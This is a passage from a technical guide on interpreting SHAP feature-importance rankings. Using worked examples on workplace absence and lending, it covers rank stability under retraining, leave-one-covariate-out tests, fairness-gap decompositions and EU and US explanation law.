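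| Site flag | 0 | −4 | −4, matched on reading |
| Review session | 0 | +2 | +2, matched on homework |

A zero in the last column is good evidence that the flag is a proxy if the flag didn't influence the matching variable. A gap that appears only after matching can mean either a suppressor or a real effect. The 2-point gap is a credible effect of the session because homework came before the exam, but the 4-point gap is not a credible effect of the site, since the reading came after the outcome it measures. Analysts should avoid matching on anything the outcome may have influenced.

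### Methods for causal questions

These checks are enough for an analyst who only wants to explain the flag's rank. An employer that wants to know what would happen if it stopped using agency staff needs a causal estimate, and should also ask how much an unrecorded factor could distort that estimate.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, provide a way to answer that question. If the flag has the same effect for everyone, the error from omitting a variable is at most

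$$\sqrt{R_Y^2\,\frac{R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}} \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of leftover outcome}}{\text{standard deviation of leftover flag}}.$$

The leftover outcome and the leftover flag are the parts of each that the recorded variables don't explain. $R_Y^2$ is the share of the variance in the leftover outcome that the omitted variable explains, and $R_D^2$ is the same share for the leftover flag.

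Suppose the employer has no shift records and estimates that agency status adds 6 days, while absence has a standard deviation of 10 days within each type of contract. If half the workforce comes from an agency, the flag's standard deviation is 0.5, so the final fraction is 10/0.5 = 20. Night work would explain 16% of the leftover variance in absence and 36% of the variance in the flag. The largest possible error is therefore $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.36/0.64} \times 20 = 6$ days, as large as the estimated effect. The employer can't calculate those percentages without the records, but it can consider whether any missing variable could plausibly be that strong.

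The formula also shows why the first check matters for the causal estimate. If other variables explained three quarters of the flag's variance, the standard deviation of its leftover part would halve. If the leftover part of absence stayed the same, an omitted variable that explained the same percentages of both leftover parts could cause an error of 12 days.

When an important driver is missing, Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment or a method that uses partial randomness. The employer probably can't assign contracts at random. But if it introduces agency staff at different plants in different years, it can compare changes in absence between plants that have switched and plants that haven't. This works only if absence at the plants would otherwise have followed similar trends.

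Finding out whom an intervention helps most requires a separate analysis. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, studied 5,099 people in a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed workers a bonus for finding a job. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th in SHAP importance for predicting the length of unemployment, but second among the variables that explained differences in the bonus's estimated effect. The ranking for the bonus's effect is fragile because the estimates behind it vary between runs. For one typical person, the estimated effect on log unemployment duration was −0.07 in the main analysis but averaged −0.15 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

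## Testing the rank by retraining and removal

A flag's rank can depend on which of several equally good models the analyst happened to train. The analyst can retrain the model to check whether the rank stays the same, and remove the flag to check whether the predictions get worse.

### Why equally good models disagree

Suppose the employer's data contain two flags, one for agency staff ($x_1$) and one for people paid by invoice ($x_2$), and the two are equal for every worker. Half the workforce has a 1 in both columns, and these workers take 4 more days of absence than the rest. The models $4x_1$, $4x_2$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2$ then make the same predictions for everyone, so the data give no reason to prefer one over the others. Under interventional SHAP, however, the agency flag's mean absolute value is 2 in the first model, 0 in the second and 1 in the third.

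The training algorithm determines which flag the model relies on more, partly by chance. A boosted-tree algorithm adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on the agency flag, it removes most of the error that the invoice flag could have explained, so later trees are less likely to split on the invoice flag. When the two flags agree for nearly everyone, the random choice of training rows can determine which one the model uses first.

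### A theorem about fixed rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turned this observation into a theorem about three properties of a ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts variable $j$ above variable $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the larger importance. It is stable if it stays the same for every model the training procedure can produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of variables without ties.

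Suppose one model gives $j$ more importance than $k$ and another gives $k$ more than $j$. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, but a ranking that is faithful to the second model has to put $k$ above $j$. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful at once.

Under its strict definition of stability, the theorem shows only that one fixed ranking can't match two models that rank the variables differently. How much this matters in practice depends on how often models' rankings differ. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must differ when two variables are exactly interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two variables' roles in a trained model then gives a second model with the same expected error and the opposite order, and random training produces each order half the time. Conditional SHAP doesn't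 avoid the problem if the two variables also have equal causal effects.

Few real pairs are that symmetrical. In a set of Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and retraining didn't put their order in doubt. In data on breast tumours, the "worst perimeter" and "worst area" of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and retraining reversed their order 48% of the time. Unrelated variables of similar importance can also switch ranks because of sampling noise.

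### How unequal the credit becomes

Caraker and colleagues also predict how far a boosted-tree model favours the variable it uses first. With $T$ trees and a correlation of $\rho$ between the variables, they assume that the first variable gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and each of its correlates gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits. The ratio of the two importances is then

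$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

The formula for the split counts assumes that the first variable captures all the information it shares with the others. A real tree divides a variable at only a few points, so it captures only part of that information. The formula was tested by training XGBoost models of 100 trees on 2,000 simulated cases and counting the splits.

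| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Trees one split deep | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Trees three splits deep | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Trees six splits deep | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Trees ten splits deep | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

At high correlations the formula predicts far more inequality than the trees show, and the depth of the trees matters more than the correlation does. Importance also isn't strictly proportional to the number of splits. In the tumour data, the SHAP value per split varied between variables by about 35% for the shallowest trees and 66% for trees six splits deep. An analyst shouldn't use the figure of 2.8 to correct a real ranking.

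These failures don't affect the theorem, which assumes only that there are two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean confirms that the formula for the ratio follows from the assumptions, but it can't confirm that XGBoost satisfies them.

### How often ranks change

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing the random seed each time. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of its models reversed the usual order of at least one pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 variables and 93% among the rest.

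They regard 68% as a lower bound, because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But a dataset is included in that figure if it has even one unstable pair, whether the swap is between the first and second variables or the 40th and 41st. Datasets with many variables have many pairs, so a high rate among them is unsurprising. A separate analysis found that the share of unstable pairs varied widely, from 168 of 435 in the tumour data to 10 of 91 in the Adult census data and 1 of 28 in California house prices. The employer's analyst should therefore check the pairs that include the agency flag.

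Changing the seed doesn't test a ranking if the training doesn't use the seed. XGBoost uses it to sample rows and columns, and with that sampling switched off, 50 seeds produced identical rankings. The rankings varied again when each model got a different 80% of the training rows, and 45 pairs were unstable. The analyst should therefore resample the rows as well as change the seed.

SHAP should be used to explain the same cases for every model. In the tumour data, 102 pairs were unstable with a fixed test set and 162 with a different test set for each model, but part of that increase came from the changing test cases. Resampling only the explained cases while keeping one model can't show how the ranking would change with another model.

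Single explanations can be less stable than the overall ranking. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income among the variables, 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants got a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models was used. The same argument applies to audits for discrimination by proxy.

### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train about 25 models, compute every variable's mean absolute SHAP in each, and rank the variables by their averages. The deployed model stays as it is. To find pairs whose order is still unclear, the analyst takes the difference between the two variables' bars in each of the $M$ models and computes

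$$Z = \frac{|\text{mean difference}|}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}/\sqrt{M}}.$$

If $Z$ is below 1.96, the two variables count as tied.

Suppose that over 25 models the agency flag's bar averages 1.5 days, the commute's averages 1.3, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4. Then $Z = 0.2/(0.4/5) = 2.5$, so the flag ranks above the commute.

Caraker and colleagues call such a pair stable, but the test establishes only the order of the averages. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, a single model reverses the order with probability $\Phi(-0.2/0.4)$, or 31%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training more models raises $Z$ without changing that 31%. The gap between the bars has to exceed 1.28 standard deviations, here about half a day, for fewer than 10% of single models to reverse the order. The share of models that put the flag first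 and the range of ranks the flag takes are both easier to explain than $Z$.

The right number of models depends on the pair. To get the order of the averages right 95% of the time, the analyst needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The employer would need 11. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. But the formula gives about 120 models for worst perimeter and worst area, and averages of 25 still reversed their order 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so every such average was the same.

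A screen that takes less computation uses one model and compares how often its trees split on each variable. In the tumour data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of all the unstable pairs, so the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a pair is stable.

An averaged ranking is not complete, because interchangeable variables tie. It is also not faithful to the model in use. If half the employer's models are $4x_1$ and half are $4x_2$, both flags get an average bar of 1, which describes neither model. Someone explaining the deployed model $4x_1$ needs the values 2 and 0, with a note that retraining could swap them. Like agreement between different types of model, a stable average rank doesn't rule out a proxy.

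### Removing the flag and refitting

Retraining with the same variables shows which one the models prefer. To learn whether they need the flag at all, the analyst can delete it, train again and compare the errors on held-out data. This is the leave-one-covariate-out method, or LOCO. Write $\mu(X)$ for the best prediction from all the variables and $\mu_{-j}(X_{-j})$ for the best prediction without variable $j$. With squared error, the loss from removing $j$ is

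$$E\bigl[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(Y-\mu(X))^2\bigr] = E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\mu(X)\mid X_{-j})\bigr].$$

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) explain in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that the right-hand side is the variation in the prediction that remains once all the other variables are known. If those variables determine the flag, no variation remains and the loss is zero, no matter how strongly the current model relies on the flag.

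They also describe a method that avoids refitting. The analyst replaces each case's flag with a random draw from its distribution given the other variables, then measures how much the model's squared error rises. For the best possible predictor, half of that rise equals the LOCO loss. The draw requires a model of the flag, which the analyst will already have from checking whether the flag is a proxy.

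Suppose the employer records night work twice, in the rota and in the payroll system, and the two records always agree. As before, night workers take 10 days of absence and day workers none, so the predictions have a variance of 25. Without either record, a model can still use the agency flag to predict 8 days for agency staff and 2 for permanent staff, which gives a variance of 9.

| Removed before refitting | Variance explained | Loss |
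|---|---|---|
| Agency flag | 25 | 0 |
| Rota record | 25 | 0 |
| Payroll record | 25 | 0 |
| Both shift records | 9 | 16 |
| All three | 0 | 25 |

Together the three variables explain everything, but an analyst who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Removing correlated variables as a group solves this. The one-hot columns of a single variable should always be removed together, and the variables that best predict the flag are good candidates for its group. Removing the rest of the group while keeping the flag also helps. Here the flag alone recovers 9 of the 25, so it partly substitutes for the shift records.

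The performance lost by removing a group of variables can still understate the group's importance if variables outside it carry the same information, as tumour stage did for the genetic variables in the colorectal cancer study.

Removal undercounts shared information but counts interactions more than once. In $3st + u$, removing either $s$ or $t$ destroys the whole interaction, which has a variance of 9, so each has a loss of 9. The loss for $u$ is 1, so the three losses add up to 19, although the output's variance is only 10.

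A small loss is also hard to measure, because it is the difference between two noisy errors. Du and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals fail when the true loss is at or near zero. The analyst should repeat the removal with several seeds and data splits, and treat a loss within the spread of the results as zero.

### Separating overlap from interaction

Overlap and interaction can cancel out, so measuring them separately helps. König and colleagues start with a variable's standalone contribution, the variance it explains by itself. The rest of its LOCO loss comes from interaction and dependence between it and the other variables. To find the part due to interaction, they fit the additive model described earlier, which rules out interactions between the flag and the other variables, and measure the variance it misses. The remainder is due to dependence.

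For the flags in the earlier examples, the parts are as follows.

| Flag | Standalone | Interaction | Dependence | LOCO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency flag, shift also in the data | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| $s$ in $3st + u$ | 0 | +9 | 0 | 9 |
| Site flag that corrects a reading | 0 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Agency flag at two plants, shift not in the data | 0 | +9 | 0 | 9 |

A redundant proxy has a negative dependence part. A reversal with no average effect has only an interaction part. The site flag, which is a suppressor, has a positive dependence part. But the second and fourth rows are identical, even though the agency flag at the two plants is only a proxy for the night rota. The method can't detect a driver that is missing from the data.

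Splitting the LOCO loss into interaction and dependence parts distinguishes two datasets that König and colleagues constructed to be indistinguishable by explained variance alone. In the dataset with an interaction and a correlation of 0.5, each variable has a LOCO loss of half the total variance. By their definition, interaction adds about 26% of the total variance to each loss and dependence subtracts the same amount. In the purely additive dataset, both parts are zero.

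Other methods change how variables share credit. Du and colleagues convert the correlated variables into independent ones, measure the importance of each new variable, and divide it among the original variables in proportion to how strongly each varies with the new one. They aim to credit every variable that carries the signal, including redundant ones.

For two variables, proportional marginal effects divide the explained variance in proportion to the variables' LOCO losses, so a redundant proxy gets nothing. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* gives the example $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_3$. The Shapley formula gives $x_3$ 20% of the variance despite its tiny coefficient, while proportional marginal effects give it 0.00005%.

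One of the simulations by Du and colleagues uses $Y = 5x_1 + \text{noise}$ and a second variable $x_2$ that is correlated with $x_1$ but has no effect. The predictable variance is 25. For normally distributed variables, the methods divide it like this:

| Method | Correlation 0.2: $x_1$ | Correlation 0.2: $x_2$ | Correlation 0.8: $x_1$ | Correlation 0.8: $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 24 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
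| Shapley shares of variance | 24.5 | 0.5 | 17 | 8 |
| Disentangled Feature Importance | 24.5 | 0.5 | 17 | 8 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Disentangled Feature Importance gives the same scores as the Shapley shares in this simple case, so its extra steps add nothing. Its scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the independent variables. As the correlation approaches 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get about 12.5 each. But for exact copies, Du and colleagues choose a different construction that gives each copy the full 25. They accept this dependence and advise analysts to report which construction they used.

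In *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, Vannucci (2026) measures how much a variable matters across many possible models. To compute her trigger index, she draws random subsets of the variables. She trains a model on each subset, adds the variable of interest if it is absent or removes it if it is present, and trains again. The index is the average squared change in prediction error, divided by four times the variance of the error across subsets. With 100 subsets, computing the index for all 20 variables in a dataset takes 2,100 rounds of training.

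In one simulation, two variables determine the outcome and a third is a proxy for one of them. In another, three variables determine the outcome and a single proxy is correlated with all three. The table gives the proxy's score as a percentage of the score of the variables it stands in for.

| Simulation and model | Trigger index | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy for one variable, random forest | 7% | 14% |
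| Proxy for one variable, XGBoost | 3% | 3% |
| Proxy for three variables, random forest | 25% | 60% |
| Proxy for three variables, XGBoost | 16% | 38% |

The proxy scores lower on the trigger index than on SHAP in three of the four rows, partly because the trigger index squares the changes in error, which shrinks small scores. Squaring the last SHAP figure turns 38% into 15%, almost the same as the trigger index. A proxy for several variables keeps a sizeable score on both measures because it helps whenever one of the three variables is missing from the subset.

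Vannucci also compared the measures on models predicting blood pressure in 4,178 people from NHANES. With a random forest, sleep duration ranked last of eight variables by SHAP but fourth by the trigger index. This difference means little, because age scored 0.893 on the index and every other variable scored between 0.011 and 0.027.

An analyst with one puzzling flag can answer most of the question with the least computation by running LOCO on the flag and on its group. The most useful addition is the decomposition by König and colleagues, which separates redundancy from interaction and needs only a few more models.

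### Dropping or adding variables on the strength of SHAP

Analysts also use SHAP rankings to decide which variables to keep. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, ranked the variables in an XGBoost model of Lending Club loans and trained simpler models on the top ten. The simpler models used 88.5% fewer variables and performed comparably to the original. Those ten variables were therefore sufficient, but the original model may still have relied on the others, and a different ten might have done at least as well.

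A model may still use a variable whose SHAP bar is short. *How to Safely Discard Features Based on Aggregate SHAP Values* (Robi Bhattacharjee, Karolin Frohnapfel and Ulrike von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a variable can have a SHAP value of zero for every real case even though the model depends on it. This can happen with just two flags that are always equal in the data and are each 1 for half the cases.

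| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | no |

The average output is 0.5. When both flags are 1, interventional SHAP gives an expected output of 1 if only $x_1$ is known and 1.5 if only $x_2$ is known. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore (0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0, and it is also 0 when both flags are 0. Yet the contrast of $x_1$ is +1 when $x_2$ is 0 and −1 when $x_2$ is 1, so a variable can have a bar of zero length even though its effect reverses. Dropping $x_1$ does no harm while the flags stay equal, but the model will respond to it as soon as they differ.

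They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. This breaks the correlations and exposes the model to the missing combinations. In the example, $x_1$ then has SHAP values of +0.25 and −0.25, so its bar is no longer zero.

Functional ANOVA shows why a small SHAP value on shuffled data is trustworthy. Shuffling makes the variables independent, so the components of the model are uncorrelated and can't cancel out on average. Each variable gets at least $1/M$ of every component it belongs to, where $M$ is the number of variables. Replacing a variable by its average effect therefore produces a root-mean-square change in the predictions of at most $M$ times the variable's root-mean-square SHAP value. With 20 variables and a root-mean-square SHAP value of 0.01 days, that change is at most 0.2 days. This limit applies to the shuffled cases as a whole, so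 the change could be larger for a rare combination.

Rankings can also help in choosing what to add to a simpler model. Suppose the employer predicts when workers will next be absent using a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event, and adds an interaction identified with SHAP. If the C-index rises by only 0.004, the new model correctly orders about four more of every thousand comparable pairs of workers. A term can be prominent in a SHAP analysis and still add very little to a model that already has most of the information.

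### Reading rank, stability and removal together

In the table, "steady" means the flag's rank is similar in nearly all retrained models. A loss is "small" if it lies within the spread of repeated runs.

| Flag's rank | Rank across retrained models | Loss without the flag | Loss without its group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Steady | Large | Large | The flag supplies information that the other variables lack. It may have its own effect, interact with another variable, correct a measurement or stand in for an unrecorded driver. |
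| High | Steady | Small | Large | The models prefer the flag, but other variables could replace it. |
| High | Changes | Small | Large | The flag and its correlates are interchangeable, so the group should share one rank. |
| High | Changes | Large | Large | The flag matters, but other variables have bars of similar length. |
| High | Either | Small | Small | The flag moves predictions without making them more accurate, or variables outside the group carry the same information. |
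| Low | Steady | Small | Large | The models get the group's information from the other variables in it. |
| Low | Steady | Large | Large | The flag may act through interactions with several variables, which share the credit. |

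## When the flag marks a protected group

When a flag records sex, ethnicity or another characteristic that discrimination law protects, the analyst has to ask whether the model treats members of the group worse than other people. The analyst can't determine this from the flag's place in a SHAP ranking, whether or not the flag is one of the model's inputs.

### When the model excludes the flag

Suppose the flag in the night-work example records whether a worker belongs to an ethnic minority instead of agency status. The employer leaves it out of the model, which predicts 10 days of absence for night workers and 0 for day workers. If the analyst adds the flag to the dataset just for the explanation, interventional SHAP gives it a value of zero for every worker, as it does for any variable the model ignores.

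But 80% of minority workers and 20% of other workers are on nights, so the average prediction is 8 days for minority workers and 2 for the rest. If the employer used the predictions to decide whose contracts to renew, minority workers would lose out as a group even though the flag's bar had zero length. The bar is zero because the model doesn't use the flag, so it is not evidence for or against proxy discrimination, in which other variables stand in for the protected characteristic.

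Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found such a gap in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Under a logistic regression without any sensitive attributes, a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group received favourable decisions at 0.67 times the comparison group's rate. A common rule of thumb treats a value below 0.8 for this disparate-impact ratio as a warning sign. A neural network ranked applicants by risk more accurately, but its ratio was 0.58.

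### When the model includes the flag

A high rank shows that the flag affects predictions, but not whom it harms. Suppose $3st + u$ is a risk score. Members and non-members have the same average score, but members in the context where membership raises the score could still have a strong complaint.

A protected flag can rank high because it prevents a gap between groups' average predictions. If the inflated readings in the site example came from members of a protected group instead of certain sites, the model $f = m - 4h$ would correct them, and its average prediction would be 12 in both groups, the same as the average outcome.

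If the employer or hospital removed the flag, the best model could use only the reading. It would predict 10 for a reading of 10, 12 for a reading of 14 and 14 for a reading of 18. Members have readings of 14 or 18, so their predictions would average 13, while non-members' predictions would average 11. Removing the flag would create a gap of 2 between groups with identical outcomes. Discrimination law may forbid using the flag even to prevent this gap, in which case the organisation would have to correct the readings instead.

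### Splitting the gap between groups

SHAP is more useful if the analyst starts from the gap in average predictions and asks which variables account for it. For each case $i$, the prediction is the average over the background data, $\phi_0$, plus the case's SHAP values:

$$f(x_i) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_{ij}.$$

Averaging this equation over group A and over group B, then subtracting, removes $\phi_0$ because it is the same in both groups. The result is

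$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = \sum_j \left(\bar\phi_{j,A} - \bar\phi_{j,B}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages within a group. The gap in average prediction is therefore the sum, over all variables, of the gap in average SHAP value.

In the linear model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the interventional SHAP value of $x_1$ is twice the difference between $x_1$ and its background mean. If $x_1$ averages 0.5 more in group A than in group B, its average SHAP value is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 higher in group A. If $x_2$ averages 0.2 less in group A, its average SHAP value is 0.2 lower there. The average prediction is therefore 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 higher in group A, and $x_2$ offsets a fifth of the gap from $x_1$.

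The calculation needs signed SHAP values. Mean absolute values don't add up to the gap, and they shrink when the group is small. The earlier flag, which adds 4 points for 5% of the data, has a bar only 0.38 points long but contributes the full 4 points to the gap. An auditor who read only the top of the ranking could miss it.

Interventional and conditional SHAP divide the gap differently among the variables, but the total is the same. The two methods give the following results in the ethnic-minority version of the night-work example.

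| Method | Gap from the flag | Gap from night work | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Conditional | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The model produces the whole gap through shifts, so an auditor who wants to know which input to investigate should use interventional SHAP.

The split still doesn't show whether the gap is justified. In this example, night workers do take 10 more days of absence, so the model is accurate for both groups. The gap might reflect workers' own choices of shift, or a supervisor who gives minority staff the worst hours, and the SHAP values would be the same in either case. Whether the gap is acceptable also depends on how the employer uses the predictions, for example to offer extra health checks to people with high predicted absence or to dismiss them.

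### Errors in the inputs and errors in the outcomes

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* applies this decomposition to simulated data on 10,000 loan applicants, in which men and women have the same true risk of default. An XGBoost model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Its trees are one split deep, so the variables can't interact. The experiments introduce errors into the records and measure the gap in average predicted log-odds between men and women.

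| Change to the data | Women's average predicted risk | Variables behind the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | About the same as men's | None |
| Records understate women's income | Higher | Reported income |
| Records omit some of women's late payments | Lower | Late payments |
| Records omit some of women's defaults | About the same | None |
| As above, plus a shopping score associated with sex | Lower | Shopping score |
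| As above, and records understate women's job history | About the same | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

In the second row, the decomposition correctly points to reported income. But it would look the same if women really earned less, and SHAP's documentation states that SHAP values alone can't distinguish these cases. If the problem is a reporting error, the lender can correct it and get a more accurate model with a smaller gap. If the difference in income is real, the lender has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk.

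A proxy can let a model reproduce errors in the recorded outcome, as the shopping score does in the simulation. The code records defaults for only 30% of women, although the true rate is 40%. None of the original four variables reveals sex, so the model can't learn this error from them. The shopping score has no connection with default, but its correlation with sex is about 0.53. When the score is added, the model uses it to reproduce the error, and women's predicted risk falls. An auditor who checked only the score's accuracy would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the default records.

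In the last row, the two errors roughly cancel. A lender that checked only the overall gap would conclude that the model treats men and women alike. But a woman with a low shopping score gets the penalty for a short job history without the offsetting benefit, so her predicted risk is too high. The decomposition shows both effects, but the lender has to look at individual cases to see whom they affect.

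The final experiment adds sex as an input. The shopping score's part of the gap moves to sex, while job history's part does not change. The documentation describes this as a way to separate errors in the recorded outcomes from errors in the inputs. That works here because the simulation gives men and women the same true risk. If women really defaulted less often for reasons missing from the data, the shopping score's part would move to sex in the same way. A lender would need independent evidence, such as a check of how its staff record defaults, to know which explanation is right.

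### Equal averages and unequal decisions

The decomposition covers only differences in average predictions, but decisions usually depend on a cut-off. Suppose every member of a group has a credit score of 0, while half of the non-members score −2 and half score +2. Both groups average 0. If the lender approves scores above 1, it approves half of the non-members and no members.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) compares whole distributions instead. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In this example it is 2, since every score must move by 2. The framework then attributes the distance to the model's predictors and records which group each difference favours.

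This is a better starting point than the gap in averages when the lender hasn't fixed a cut-off or expects to change it. If the cut-off is fixed, the analyst should compare approval rates directly. SHAP can also explain the approve-or-refuse decision itself, coded as 1 or 0, and the decomposition then adds up to the gap in approval rates.

### The fairness-audit theorem

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model relies more on postcode, a possible proxy for ethnicity, than on income. An audit of a single model "flags" the proxy if it has the larger importance, but retraining can change the order of correlated variables. Caraker and colleagues derive a theorem about fairness audits from their general result on rankings. If the proxy and an unprotected variable are strongly correlated and have similar average importance across retrained models, an audit flags the proxy with a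 probability of about one half. Two auditors who examine separately trained models therefore disagree about half the time.

The result is sound if the two variables are interchangeable, but the stated condition is too loose. For a single model, it allows the average importances to differ by nearly two standard deviations of their difference across models. If they differ by one standard deviation and the differences are normally distributed, the audit ranks the more important variable first 84% of the time. Two auditors would disagree in 27% of cases, which is poor but well below the 50% expected if the rankings were random.

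The evidence on how strongly variables must be correlated before their ranking becomes unstable is also inconsistent. Caraker and colleagues report two experiments with a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients that differ by 0.2. Retraining reversed the order 48% of the time in one and never in the other. In a lending example, the main reason for refusal changed between models for 20% of cases at a correlation of 0.3, for none at 0.5 to 0.7, and for 28% at 0.9. Correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an audit is reliable, and the auditor has to retrain the model to find out.

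Caraker and colleagues extend the argument to several protected characteristics. If an audit has to get the order right for three pairs and has a 50% chance on each, it gets all three right one time in eight. This assumes the three results are independent, which they may not be when they come from the same model.

The theorem also covers only the order of two variables. Auditors can ask other questions with more stable answers, such as how much the average prediction differs between groups. Suppose a postcode flag and a low-income flag are equal for every applicant, and both are 1 for 75% of a protected group and 25% of everyone else. The models $4x_1$ and $4x_2$ make the same predictions, so both have an average gap of 4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2 between the groups.

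| Model | Gap from postcode | Gap from income | Gap from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $4x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An auditor who averages over retrained models could report that the training procedure produces a gap of 2 and that postcode and income together account for it. If the variables weren't interchangeable, the average might also show which one the retrained models usually rely on more. The auditor still has to calculate the contrasts for the lender's current model to find out which one that model uses.

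A developer can also manipulate an explanation to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute, so an auditor should have access to the model's predictions as well as the explanations.

### What European law requires

The leading European judgment on explaining automated decisions concerns an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too weak. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

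On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people have a right to an explanation of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

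A ranking by mean absolute SHAP would almost certainly fail this test, because it doesn't explain one person's result. The SHAP values for the person's own prediction come closer to passing, but their signs can mislead, as they do for some members in $2s + 3st + u$. If the output is a risk score, the company might tell such a member that membership counted against her when it actually lowered her score.

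The court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For a flag, the company could report the contrast, which is how much the result would change if the flag were switched. For income, it could state the level at which it would have accepted the application. Neither calculation needs SHAP values, although SHAP may help the company choose which variables to mention.

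The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Under *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), such a system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A SHAP ranking could form part of the documentation, but on its own it wouldn't help an employer interpret a particular worker's score.

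Caraker and colleagues argue that the article also obliges providers to disclose that SHAP audits are unreliable for correlated variables, because this unreliability is a foreseeable source of risk. This is their interpretation, not a court's. Their argument is most persuasive when the provider supplies SHAP rankings with the system and expects customers to act on them.

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, separately entitles the people affected to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, concludes that the GDPR right takes priority where both could apply. BEUC also wants the 2025 judgment to guide how Article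 86 is interpreted. If courts agree, a SHAP ranking would be insufficient under Article 86 for the same reasons.

The starting date of this right is uncertain. The amending regulation left Article 86 under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An employer would be unwise to assume it has no duty to explain before then, especially as the GDPR already applies.

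Auditing a group gap also requires data on who belongs to the group, even if the model doesn't use it. The GDPR restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The amending regulation's new Article 4a allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias, though for most systems it doesn't require them to. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective. They must also restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that this permission took effect when the regulation entered into force in July 2026.

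### What US law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to disclose the principal reasons. The reasons must be specific to the applicant, so a lender can draw them from that applicant's SHAP values but not from a ranking for the whole model. The reasons it finds will depend on the background data used to compute those values.

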